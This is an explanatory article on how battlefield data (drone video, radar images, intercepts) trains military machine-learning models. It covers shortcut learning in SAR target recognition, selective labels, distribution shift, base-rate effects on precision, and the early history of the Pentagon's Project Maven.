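# Battlefield data as training material and the behavior it instills in models

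## What battlefield data is and how a model learns from it

Battlefield data is what armed forces record during military operations, including drone video, radar images, intercepted communications, position logs, strike results and written reports. Armies gather most of it for immediate use, so that a commander can see the ground or an analyst can work out what an attack achieved. Since the 1990s they have also used it to train machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The war in Ukraine has greatly increased the supply. One Ukrainian system began in 2022 as a way to show commanders the drone footage of all nearby crews side by side. By December 2024 it had collected 2 million hours of video, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, and the man behind it was calling the archive food for AI.

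Armies use the resulting models in three main ways. In targeting, a model finds and classifies military objects in sensor data, a task called automatic target recognition (ATR). In navigation, it steers a drone by the camera image when satellite positioning fails, or holds the drone on a chosen target over the last part of the flight (terminal guidance). In decision support, it ranks, recommends or summarizes for a human who formally decides. The same data archive can support several of these uses. In August 2026, Britain was considering Ukrainian data for both decision support and target identification, according to Rozouvan (2026) in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*.

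### Kinds of data

Images come from satellites, high-altitude reconnaissance drones and small quadcopters a few dozen meters up, and the same tank looks quite different in each. The Ukrainian database that Britain gained access to holds material from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*. Radar builds images from the echoes of its own radio pulses, so it works at night and through cloud, but its images look little like photographs.

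Battlefield data also includes sound and text. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Washington think tank's study based on dozens of interviews, describes Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and cruise missiles flying too low for radar. The study also describes three kinds of text that reach the Ukrainian military: transcripts of intercepted Russian communications, chat messages among soldiers, and reports that civilians send through chatbots. All of this goes into Delta, the military's shared digital map, at tens of terabytes a day.

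Position logs and strike results often serve as the correct answers that a model learns to predict from video. A navigation model can learn to estimate a drone's position from footage of the ground below by training on a log of where the drone really was. Another model can learn which angles of attack tend to succeed from a record of which strikes worked.

### One frame, from the camera to the model and back

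Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a tree line, and one frame shows a tank half under the branches. Several people will make decisions about that frame before a model learns from it.

The camera records the scene as a grid of pixels, each stored as a set of numbers. Altitude, lens, compression and weather affect those numbers. At 30 frames a second, an hour of flight produces 108,000 frames, most of them nearly identical to the frames just before and after them.

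Nobody labels every frame, so somebody has to choose which ones to label. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, reported in August 2026 that its collection had reached 5 million annotated frames and that it keeps adding data with "practical value in combat conditions." That rule is sensible, but it excludes data that looks useless today.

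An annotator then draws a box around the tank and labels it "tank." The annotator must decide whether the box includes the gun barrel or the shadow, and whether a burned-out hull still counts as a tank. When volunteers and private firms shared the labeling work in Ukraine, the ministry's team wrote common rules for them on matters such as image resolution and season. By contrast, the Pentagon's software-buying rules set no program-level expectations for where training data comes from or how anyone checks the labels, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), which applied those rules to hypothetical scenarios.

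Training comes next. The model takes in the pixels and puts out a number *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the marked area shows a tank. A formula compares *p* with the label *y*, which is 1 for "tank" and 0 for "no tank." A common choice is the binary cross-entropy:

error = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the label is "tank" and the model puts out 0.9, the error is about 0.1. If it puts out 0.1, the error is about 2.3. The training program then works out how each of the model's internal numbers contributed to the error and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this over the whole collection, many times. (A working detector also has to place the box, which adds a further term to the formula.)

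Developers test the trained model on frames they kept out of training. CSIS reports that the Ukrainian ministry's team built a separate test set. For a model meant to detect a particular Russian tank, the set includes images of that tank in other colors, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone netting.

In use, the model runs on live video, either on a server or on a chip in the drone itself, and raises an alert when its output passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more tanks but produces more false alarms. The drones keep recording, and the new footage goes into the training set. Ukraine's ministry adds data daily, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, and the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone for its model to recognize the sound.

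### The model learns whatever predicts the label

The error formula contains a label and a probability but no reference to tanks, so any pattern in the pixels that brings the probability closer to the label will reduce the error. Such patterns include the gun barrel, track marks in mud, and the lettering that one make of drone prints in the corner of its video.

If a brigade films most of its tanks in winter and most of its empty tree lines in summer, a model that distinguishes snow from leaves will score almost as well on that footage as one that recognizes tanks. The training procedure has no mechanism for favoring the tank over the snow as a cue. Engineers call this shortcut learning, and some early military cases came from radar target recognition. Correcting it requires footage in which snow does not predict a tank, such as tanks in summer and empty snowy woods, so adding more footage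 from the same brigade would not help.

The labeler's meaning is lost in much the same way. An annotator may use "tank" to mean an enemy vehicle that can still fight, but if other annotators gave burned-out hulls the same label, the model's output will mean something closer to "a shape that people in this project put boxes around." The gap between what the labeler meant and what the model learned is widest for proxy labels, which stand in for something no sensor records, such as a communication pattern used to indicate membership of an armed group.

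Inspecting the data beforehand catches only some of this. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) point out that models pick up patterns their developers are unlikely to notice. Even if a developer deletes ethnicity from a data set, the model can still depend on it, because other recorded facts correlate with it.

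### What never enters the data

Sellers of combat footage stress that it is real. In June 2026, the American labeling company Enabled Intelligence began offering what it describes as more than half a million hours of drone video from Ukraine. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, said that buyers get "every weather condition, every terrain type," according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). Real footage contains clutter that simulations tend to leave out. But a large archive can still have gaps, and in a military archive those gaps are not random.

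Some recordings come from failed flights. CSIS puts the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it, and names electronic warfare and lack of operator skill among the reasons. It does not break the failures down by cause, so the share due to jamming is unknown. If video reaches the archive only over the radio link, the recording of a jammed flight stops before the drone reaches the target. Footage of the final seconds of an attack, which matters most for terminal guidance, will then come disproportionately from places where the link held, so a model meant for use under jamming would have to learn mostly from flights that were not jammed.

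Uneven attention also distorts the data. Ukraine's video system gives high priority to feeds with many visible events and low priority to flights over relatively empty fields. That makes sense when analysts are scarce, but a well-hidden gun in a field that looks empty never gets a label. If the frame enters the training set anyway, the model learns to ignore the gun as background, which is worse than not having the example. Blanchard and Bruun note that a data set can list past targets in a region correctly and still be skewed, because forces watched certain places and groups more closely and therefore struck them more often.

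In some strikes, an analyst judges that a building holds a command post, a missile destroys it, and no one checks what was inside, so the true label is missing. If the file records the analyst's judgment as the outcome, the next model will train on a guess as if it were confirmed.

Statisticians know this problem from civilian settings such as lending, where a bank learns who repays only among the people it lent to. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe the general problem, in which past decisions hide the true outcomes of some cases, and argue that standard corrections for skewed samples often fail. The medical version is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors establish the truth only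 for patients they selected for a definitive examination.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proved that there is no useful general limit on how far retraining on such data can lead a model astray, using an example small enough to follow by hand. The paper's applications are loans and medical tests, but the example carries over easily to targeting. Suppose there are two kinds of object, A and B. All of them are real targets, and B is nine times as common as A. The model has one adjustable number, which runs from 0 to some maximum. At 0, the model treats both kinds alike. The higher the number, the more confidently it scores A as a target and B as harmless.

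Now suppose that forces strike and check only what the model flags, and that the number starts slightly above 0, so that the model flags only A. Every check confirms the model's prediction. Retraining on these results drives the number to its maximum, because more confidence about A always reduces the error on A. The model then classifies B as harmless with the highest confidence it can reach. If someone had checked both kinds, retraining would have moved the number to 0. The whole error comes from checking only what the model flagged, since the enemy's behavior did not change.

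Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the unexamined cases in the training set and assuming the worst about their labels, within a range that the developer considers possible. In a simulated lending problem, this method came close to the result of training with complete labels. However, the developer needs some grounds for choosing the range, and those may be hard to find after a strike that nobody checked.

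### When training and use differ

Even a complete and correctly labeled archive describes the past. Write *x* for an input, such as the pixels of a frame, and *y* for its correct label. The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) states how often each combination of input and label occurs. Distribution shift means that P(*x*, *y*) in training differs from P(*x*, *y*) in use. The joint distribution splits into parts in two ways,

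P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*),

where P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of a label given the input. The forms of shift differ in which part moves.

**Changed inputs** (covariate shift) occur when P(*x*) changes while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A harder case arose in Ukraine in 2022. The ministry's volunteers had trained their first models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. When Russian forces retreated from the north and the fighting settled into a front line, the team had to turn to drone video, with new viewpoints, resolutions and object sizes. The correct label for a tank had not changed, but the models had learned to recognize tanks as seen from the roadside.

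**Changed base rates** (label shift) occur when P(*y*) changes while P(*x* | *y*) stays the same, so the same kinds of object appear in different proportions. During the invasion, military columns drove past the roadside cameras. After the retreat, the view was the same and a Russian armored vehicle would have looked the same, but hardly any came by. An alert was therefore much less likely to be correct than before, even though the model hadn't changed.

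**Concept shift**, or concept drift, is a change in what a label means, so P(*y* | *x*) itself changes. *Drift Happens* (2026) notes that identical inputs may correspond to different labels at different times. For example, ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting module that CSIS describes, recognizes civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks. "Military vehicle" may be the right label for a plain minivan on a stretch of front where soldiers have started to ride to their positions in minivans, but it is the wrong label in a town that families are leaving, even though the pixels can be the same. Adding more of the old footage makes the problem worse because its labels are now false and someone has to correct them.

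These categories are less distinct in practice, and authors define them differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance* also counts the appearance of a new class as label shift, which would cover the new drone types that Zvook has to learn. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) adds a category for adversarial shift, where someone chooses inputs to make the system err. In a war, an opponent can cause any of these changes on purpose.

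*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* also observes that people usually diagnose concept drift by noticing a pattern in a system's errors. That requires knowing which outputs were errors, and this information is often missing after a strike.

### Recall, precision and base rate

A detector's recall is the share of real targets that it detects. Its precision is the share of its detections that are real targets. The base rate is how common real targets are among everything it examines.

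Suppose a system examines 10,000 objects, of which 50 are targets, a base rate of 0.5%. It detects 70% of the targets, so it finds 35 and misses 15. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,950 objects, which produces about 100 false alarms. Of its roughly 135 alerts, 35 are correct, a precision of about 26%. Roughly three in four alerts are false, even though the system wrongly flags only 1% of non-targets.

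With *r* for recall, *f* for the share of harmless objects that the system flags, and *b* for the base rate, the general formula is

precision = *rb* / [*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)].

The base rate has a large effect, as the same detector shows in three different places:

| Targets among 10,000 objects | Targets found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 95 | 79% |
| 50 | 35 | about 100 | 26% |
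| 5 | 3 or 4 | about 100 | 3% |

An army that tests a detector on a busy front and then uses it over a quiet district moves down this table, even though the detector hasn't changed. Whether 26% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. It may be excellent for a tool that tells an analyst which video to open, but it would be appalling for a weapon that attacks without further checking.

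Published figures rarely allow this calculation. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine states that its system detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, day and night. This is a recall figure, and the ministry gives no false-alarm rate with it, so nobody can derive the precision (the 1% above is an invented number). The recall may also be overstated, because a tester can count only the targets that somebody eventually found. A vehicle that both the model and the analysts missed does not lower the score.

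CSIS gives Zvook a false-positive rate of 1.6% but does not specify what it is a percentage of. If 1.6% of alerts are false, its alerts are very reliable. If 1.6% of harmless sounds set off an alert, a station that picks up a thousand cars and birds for every drone would produce 16 false alarms per drone. The Ukrainian military switches radars on mainly in response to Zvook's alerts, which suggests the first reading, but only indirectly.

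### Language models

A large language model (LLM) learns by predicting what comes next in a text. The text itself contains the answer, so this stage needs no annotators, although developers usually train the model further on examples and ratings of good replies. The error measure is again a form of cross-entropy, and the same kinds of distribution shift apply, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sets out.

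Battlefield data is very different from the largely public writing that general-purpose models learn from. Orders, intercepts and staff estimates are kept on closed military networks, so these models have probably seen little or no operational data. This is an inference from where the records are kept, since developers do not publish full lists of their training text. The models have learned about war from histories, news reports, published doctrine, memoirs and novels. People wrote most of these after the event or for an audience, and they wrote far more about crises and battles than about uneventful weeks.

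Researchers who test these models face a similar limit. *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of 136 scenarios for evaluating LLMs in military decisions, draws on open-source accounts of conflicts since the Second World War, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. The scenarios describe real events, but they differ from the incomplete and partly wrong reports that a staff officer has at the time.

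## Radar target recognition since the 1990s: high scores that came from the background

Radar researchers have long documented and measured shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that merely accompanies its target. For more than 25 years, they have compared recognition programs on one public set of radar images of parked military vehicles. The best programs now identify the vehicle correctly in about 99% of test images. A program trained and tested on the same images with the vehicle deleted still identifies it correctly in nearly three quarters of them.

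The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which sends out pulses from a moving aircraft, drone or satellite. A computer combines the echoes from along the flight path as if one very long antenna had received them, which makes the image much sharper than the small real antenna could. A vehicle's metal corners and plates appear as bright points where they reflect a pulse straight back. The vehicle also casts a dark shadow over the area behind it, which the pulses cannot reach. Grass, soil and trees return a grainy echo called clutter. The bright points shift or vanish as the radar circles a tank or its pulses arrive at a steeper angle, so one tank can produce very different images.

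### Ten vehicles on grass

In 1993, Lincoln Laboratory proposed the first system for recognizing targets in SAR images, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The system searched a large image for candidate regions, discarded those that held only natural clutter, and classified the rest. The image set that became dominant in the field mainly tests the classification step.

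The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, collected that set in the mid-1990s and later published part of it. They called the set MSTAR, for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. It shows ten vehicles from almost every side, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, armored personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Each vehicle stands in the center of its image on flat, open grass. The collection covered three grassy sites, but most of the public images come from one, as *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out.

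In the standard test, a model trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and then classifies 3,203 images taken at 15°. The depression angle, called the viewing angle from here on, is how far below the horizontal the radar points.

Researchers had reasons to take a rising score on this test as progress. The test images were new to the model and came from a slightly different angle than the training images. Some of the vehicles look much alike, and random guessing would get only 10% right. Laboratories could use the same training and test images, so their results were comparable, and there was little else to compare them on. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017), in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, noted that developers had evaluated most existing algorithms on MSTAR. By Liu and colleagues' count, more than half of the studies in the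 field still rely on it.

But a change of 2° leaves the ground looking almost the same too. In 2004 Schumacher and Rosenbach compared results on MSTAR with results on images from the British company QinetiQ, and in 2005 Schumacher and Schiller returned to the problem. They found that several recognition methods owed their high scores to identical clutter in the training and test images, and they warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions, as Shaya (2026) recounts in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*

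One grass field can reveal which of ten vehicles is parked on it, perhaps because each vehicle stayed on its own patch while the aircraft made both passes. The same bumps and tufts would then surround the vehicle in both sets of images, and a model could learn the patch. This explanation is a guess, because the collection details that might settle the question are not public.

Later studies confirmed the warning with neural networks. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing examined a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. In 2021, Belloni's group deleted the clutter from a trained network's test images, and accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as when they hid the vehicle instead (27%). Part of that fall may be due to the deletion itself, since the network was never trained on images with blank backgrounds. Geng and colleagues avoided this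 problem by replacing the clutter with other clutter, and accuracy still fell to between 50% and 60%.

### Deleting the vehicle

All of these studies used MSTAR, and most used small networks and single training runs. Shaya asked whether newer data and newer models had removed the problem. The newer data was ATRNet-STAR, which Liu's group at China's National University of Defense Technology built to replace MSTAR. It shows 40 civilian vehicle types in city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare-soil scenes. A drone carried the radar. Eight people spent six months collecting the images, and another 14 spent about four months labeling them. Shaya points out that the published total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems.

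Shaya's main network, ConvNeXt-Small, was pretrained on ordinary photographs. Shaya trained separate copies of it on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blanked out, and on images with everything outside such a square blanked out. Each copy was tested on images masked in the same way as its training images, so testing did not introduce an unfamiliar blank area. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a given test, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size.

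In ATRNet-STAR the vehicles are not centered, so the position of the square might have been a clue. To test this, another copy of the model received only the outline of the mask, without the radar image. Its accuracy was 5.2%, against 2.5% for random guessing, so position is a very weak clue.

Each figure below is the average of three training runs with different random starting conditions. The runs differed by about one percentage point or less.

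| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the blank square left only a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide. Accuracy was nearly the same with a much smaller square (74.9%), so the clue is spread across the clutter rather than confined to the edge of the vehicle.

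The vehicle alone is enough for 98.5% on MSTAR, so the first two columns do not mean that 73.3 points of the score came from the background. A network trained on whole images could have used either source of information. The table does not show which one it used, but the new scenes help to answer that.

For familiar scenes, ATRNet-STAR's official split assigns images to training and testing at random. The radar recorded every view in four polarizations (orientations of the radar wave), each saved as a separate image, so the same vehicle on the same ground can appear in both sets. This probably accounts for part of the 63.3%, and it means that collecting images in five kinds of scene did not by itself remove the shortcut.

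### New scenes

For the last column, the networks trained on sandstone and bare soil and then classified vehicles in the city, at the factory and in woodland. The network given the whole image scored 96.8% on held-out images from its training scenes but only 22.8% in the three new settings, where the network given only the vehicle scored 30.8%. The background led the whole-image network to wrong answers, so that network must have been using it.

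Even so, the background directly accounts for only a small part of the collapse, since removing it recovered 8 of the 74 points lost. The "vehicle only" images still contained some ground. The visible square was 80 pixels wide and the typical box around a vehicle was 45 by 45, so roughly two thirds of the square lay outside the box. A tighter mask might recover more, or it might cut off the shadow, which helps to identify the vehicle. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from changes to the vehicle's own image. Liu and colleagues show that buildings and trees can hide part of a vehicle, and that echoes from treetops can overlap it in the image.

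The low figures do not depend on Shaya's choice of network. Liu and colleagues had tested ten networks on the same change of scene, and the best, HDANet, reached 33.6%. HDANet also learns to outline the vehicle during training, which fits the idea that separating vehicle from ground helps. In woodland the ten networks scored between 2% and 28%.

If an army has few images of an enemy's newest vehicle, they probably come from only a few places, perhaps a parade ground and the test range where engineers parked a captured example. A model can learn to recognize the test range instead of the vehicle and still score very well on held-out images from the same collection. The error would appear only when the vehicle was somewhere else.

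### A model trained on radar images

A network trained first on radar images might give more weight to the vehicle than one trained first on photographs. SARATR-X is a radar foundation model, which means it was trained on a broad collection of data so that others can adapt it to particular tasks. Its developers, from the same Chinese university, trained it to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images.

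Shaya adapted SARATR-X to both image sets and repeated the masking. On whole images from familiar scenes, it performed like the photograph-trained network. With the vehicle deleted, it scored higher than that network in every run, reaching 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, a lead of 4 to 6 points. So it had become better at exploiting the background, which the ordinary benchmark score did not show. In new scenes, it reached 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% on the vehicle alone.

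Shaya suggests, but did not test, the explanation that filling in hidden patches of mostly empty terrain may teach a model a great deal about terrain. The comparison also covers only one radar foundation model, adapted in one way. Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X slightly ahead of a ConvNeXt network in new scenes (19.5% against 16.5%), so which of the two does better there depends on how the developer trains them. Both scored far lower than in familiar scenes.

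### Viewing angles and gaps in the library

MSTAR's standard test changes the viewing angle by 2°. An aircraft that flies higher or passes closer to its target can change the angle by much more. ATRNet-STAR has images at 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°, and Shaya used them to measure how much a larger difference hurts recognition. Every network received the same amount of data, 230 images per vehicle type, whether from one angle or several.

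Accuracy depended mostly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Networks trained at a single angle had scored 83% to 89% on held-back images from that angle. Accuracy varied widely even at the same gap, from 37% to 73% at 15°, and steep views at 60° were the hardest to recognize.

Training on more angles did not help when the number of images stayed fixed. A network trained only at 30° identified 71.0% of vehicles at 45°. One trained on the same number of images, split between 15° and 30°, identified 63.9%, because it had fewer images from the more useful angle. If an army can obtain only a few hundred images of a new vehicle, this result favors collecting them near the angle from which its aircraft will view the vehicle. The advice might change with plenty of images at every angle, a case Shaya did not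 test.

The radar's viewing direction also matters. Liu and colleagues trained networks on views from one 60° sector around the vehicles and tested them on the remaining 300°, where the best network scored 29%. A single pass by a reconnaissance aircraft may supply views from only one such sector.

Real image libraries are uneven. An army may have decades of T-72 images taken from many angles but only a few images of its successor, all from one angle. Shaya imitated this by training networks on images from two angles, with 30 vehicle types shown at both and ten only at the first, and then testing them on images from the second. Shaya rotated the groups so that each of the 40 types was at some point missing from the second angle in training.

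| Gap for the missing vehicles | Accuracy on them when no vehicle has images at the test angle | Accuracy on them when most other vehicles do | Share of their images classified as one of those other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° (from 30° to 45°) | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° (from 15° to 45°) | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° (from 15° to 60°) | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Better data on the other vehicles made the network worse at recognizing the missing ones. Shaya attributes this to another shortcut, in which the network treated the look of a 60° view as evidence for the 30 well-covered vehicles because every training image with that look showed one of them. Out of 100 images of a missing vehicle taken at 60°, the network named about nine correctly and labeled about 90 as a well-covered vehicle.

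An army might not notice this. The network still correctly identified 68.6% of the well-covered vehicles at 60°. If only one of 40 types were missing and the same rates held, overall accuracy would drop by about one and a half points. Reports from the front would show the enemy's familiar vehicles and almost none of the new one.

Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the published results show only which vehicle the network selected, not the probabilities it assigned. The network also could not output "unknown." It is therefore unclear whether a low probability would have warned the user.

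Shaya proposes a simple safeguard. The operator knows the angle of each image, so software can compute how far that angle is from the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle and send the case to an analyst if the gap is large. The check has to cover every candidate, because the vehicle that the network wrongly names usually has library images at the right angle, and checking only that vehicle would miss the problem. But if one poorly covered vehicle is enough to trigger a review, an analyst may have to look at nearly every image taken at that angle. The check also can't flag a vehicle that is missing from the library, because there is no distance to compute.

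ATRNet-STAR shows cars, buses and trucks. Tanks have moving turrets and guns, and their crews try to hide the vehicles, so the study's percentages may not carry over to military targets. Shaya was the study's only author, but the results for scenes and angles have independent support. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt network on images taken at 15°, using more than twice as many as Shaya. It identified 63% of vehicles at 30°, 45% at 45° and 21% at 60°, compared with Shaya's 55%, 41% and 22%. The partial-library result and the masking tests on ATRNet-STAR rest on Shaya's work alone, although others can repeat them with the public code.

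### Simulated images

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) write in *Soft Segmented Randomization* that it is nearly impossible to obtain radar images of certain foreign tanks directly. Engineers can simulate such images by building a three-dimensional model of the tank from photographs, drawings and video and assigning reflective properties to its surfaces. A program then calculates how radar pulses would bounce off the model. It can repeat this for every angle, with the turret turned or the fuel tank removed, which would be too expensive to do with a real radar. Each simulated image comes with a correct label.

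A model trained on simulated radar images loses accuracy on real ones because the simulation gets the vehicle's shape slightly wrong, ignores some reflections, and usually represents the ground as a uniform rough surface. Since the training images contain no real ground, the network may learn features that exist only in the simulated ground.

In 2019, the US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, a dataset for studying this gap that pairs real images of ten military vehicles with simulated images from the same angles. Part of the dataset is public, and US government staff and contractors can use all of it, according to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, which adds that early research had not conclusively solved the problem.

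Kim and colleagues trained eight networks on SAMPLE's simulated images alone. The networks' average accuracy on real images ranged from 36% to 79%. The team then varied the simulated images at random during training. Their software split each image's brightness values into three overlapping groups, two mostly for ground and shadow and one mostly for the vehicle. It altered the first two groups, left the third alone, and added noise to the whole image. The networks could no longer rely on the ground looking a particular way, and their average accuracy rose to between 88% and 95%.

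In *IRASNet*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) cut out the vehicle and its shadow and discarded the ground, but a standard network's accuracy on real images then fell from 94% to 70%. The cutting software worked well on simulated images but lost parts of real vehicles that stood out less from the ground. The team instead trained a network to suppress the ground clutter internally, and it reached 97.4% on real images. They also estimated how much each part of an image contributed to the network's decisions. Clutter accounted for 6% of the total, compared with 36% for an earlier method.

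SAMPLE is a favorable test, though. Its public images show the vehicles only from directions between 10° and 80°, and its makers adjusted the simulated vehicles to match the real ones closely. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) cites a set of techniques that scored almost 95% on SAMPLE. In the team's earlier work, a slightly less favorable setup reduced this score to 66%.

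For their new experiment, which the French defense ministry funded, Camus and colleagues ran two simulators on the same ordinary three-dimensional vehicle models from the internet. One simulator searched the models for the standard shapes that dominate a radar echo, such as plates and corners, and the other traced large numbers of rays. Tested on MSTAR vehicles seen from all sides, networks trained on images from the first simulator reached 80.6% accuracy, and those trained on images from the second reached 86.4%. Combining the two raised accuracy only to 87.9%. The networks misclassified one in five T-72s as the similar T-62.

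That 88% may be better evidence of vehicle recognition than the usual 99% on MSTAR. These networks were trained on simulated ground with randomly varied clutter, without any images of the MSTAR field, so they could not have memorized which patch of grass belonged to which vehicle.

Kim's and Jang's teams also tested their methods on new backgrounds by pasting real vehicles into other radar scenes. Accuracy stayed high, at 88% to 94% for Kim's networks and 93% for Jang's, compared with 23% to 34% for the best networks when ATRNet-STAR's scenes changed. The tests differ in several ways, including the number of vehicle types, but pasting also makes the test easier because it changes the ground and leaves the vehicle's own echo almost untouched. A vehicle parked under real trees is partly hidden, and its echo mixes with echoes from the branches.

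An army that trains its models entirely on simulated images still needs real ones. Camus and colleagues conclude that the few real images available of a target are more useful for adjusting the simulator and checking the finished model than for training. If all of those images come from one field, the check will miss the same errors that tests on MSTAR missed.

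## Project Maven since 2017: labeling drone video for the Pentagon

Project Maven is the US military's main program for training models on its own surveillance footage. It began in April 2017 with six people, whose first task was to get software to pick out objects in drone video. By 2026, every US combatant command had adopted a targeting system that used Maven's models, and American forces were using it in the war against Iran. Few accuracy figures for Maven are public, and most come from journalists' interviews or officials' remarks.

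### More video than analysts could watch

In 2017 a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of the video that one drone recorded over Iraq or Syria, according to Allen (2017) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They counted cars and people on a screen and typed the counts into a spreadsheet or a PowerPoint slide. Nobody looked at most of the footage. But after a roadside bomb went off, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted the bomb and where they had come from.

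Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven on April 26, 2017, in a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work wanted help with drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State, and the first duty he listed for the team was to "organize a data-labeling effort." Hiring 1,000 more analysts was not feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), which covered a speech by Maven's first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan.

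Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem with plenty of data and no lives at stake, so officials presented Maven as an aid to intelligence analysts. The Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, whose 2026 book *Project Maven* draws on hundreds of interviews, concluded that Maven's founders had meant it for targeting from the beginning (interview in Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*).

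### Thirty-eight classes

Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven day to day, said in July 2017 that the team was focusing on 38 classes of objects, chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Cukor considered data preparation "inherently governmental" work, so government analysts and engineers cleaned and labeled the footage themselves. A commercial labeling company, which Cukor did not name, supported this work with services on classified and unclassified networks.

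By December they had labeled more than 150,000 images one at a time, and they hoped to have 1 million by the end of January 2018. A single drone camera can record 150,000 frames in under an hour and a half, so the set was useful only if the images came from many different flights. Allen lists altitude, viewing angle, image resolution and the density of objects among the conditions the set had to cover. Divided evenly, 150,000 images would be fewer than 4,000 per class, although one image can show several classes. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labeled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book.

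Companies built the models. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts from the book that, before Maven formally existed, one of Cukor's colleagues paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 for a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Google, Microsoft and several startups then joined. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested, but Maven kept using Google's algorithms in Afghanistan. Another company maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought it and ended the work.

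### What a list of classes leaves out

A model can answer only with the classes its developers gave it. A common design computes a score *z* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

These probabilities always add up to 1. If a model with three vehicle classes (car, truck and armored vehicle) is shown a tractor and gives those classes scores of 0, 2 and 1, it assigns probabilities of 9% to car, 67% to truck and 24% to armored vehicle. It can't output "tractor" or "none of these." Developers can add a class for everything else, or have the model score each class separately so that all the scores can be low. But the model may then treat the tractor as background, which doesn't help an analyst who needs to know that a farmer is there.

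Some of Maven's early errors may have come from gaps in its list of object classes. In Somalia in 2017 its algorithms labeled clouds as school buses, and in Afghanistan the next year they labeled trees as people and rocks as buildings. A model with no class for clouds can only ignore a cloud or label it as something else. Poor training data could have produced the same mistakes, and the published accounts do not establish the cause.

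A correct label can also leave out the most important information. "Person" is correct for both a fighter and a shepherd, and "building" for both a barracks and a school, so even a model that applied these labels perfectly would not distinguish one from the other. Allen noted in 2017 that little depended on counting cars, but that the same video could help decide whether someone was taking part in hostilities and could lawfully be attacked.

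For the same reason, it mattered how the software marked a detection. In Somalia the team had to choose between drawing a box around a person and covering the person with a colored blob. A blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

### From Somalia to the Philippines

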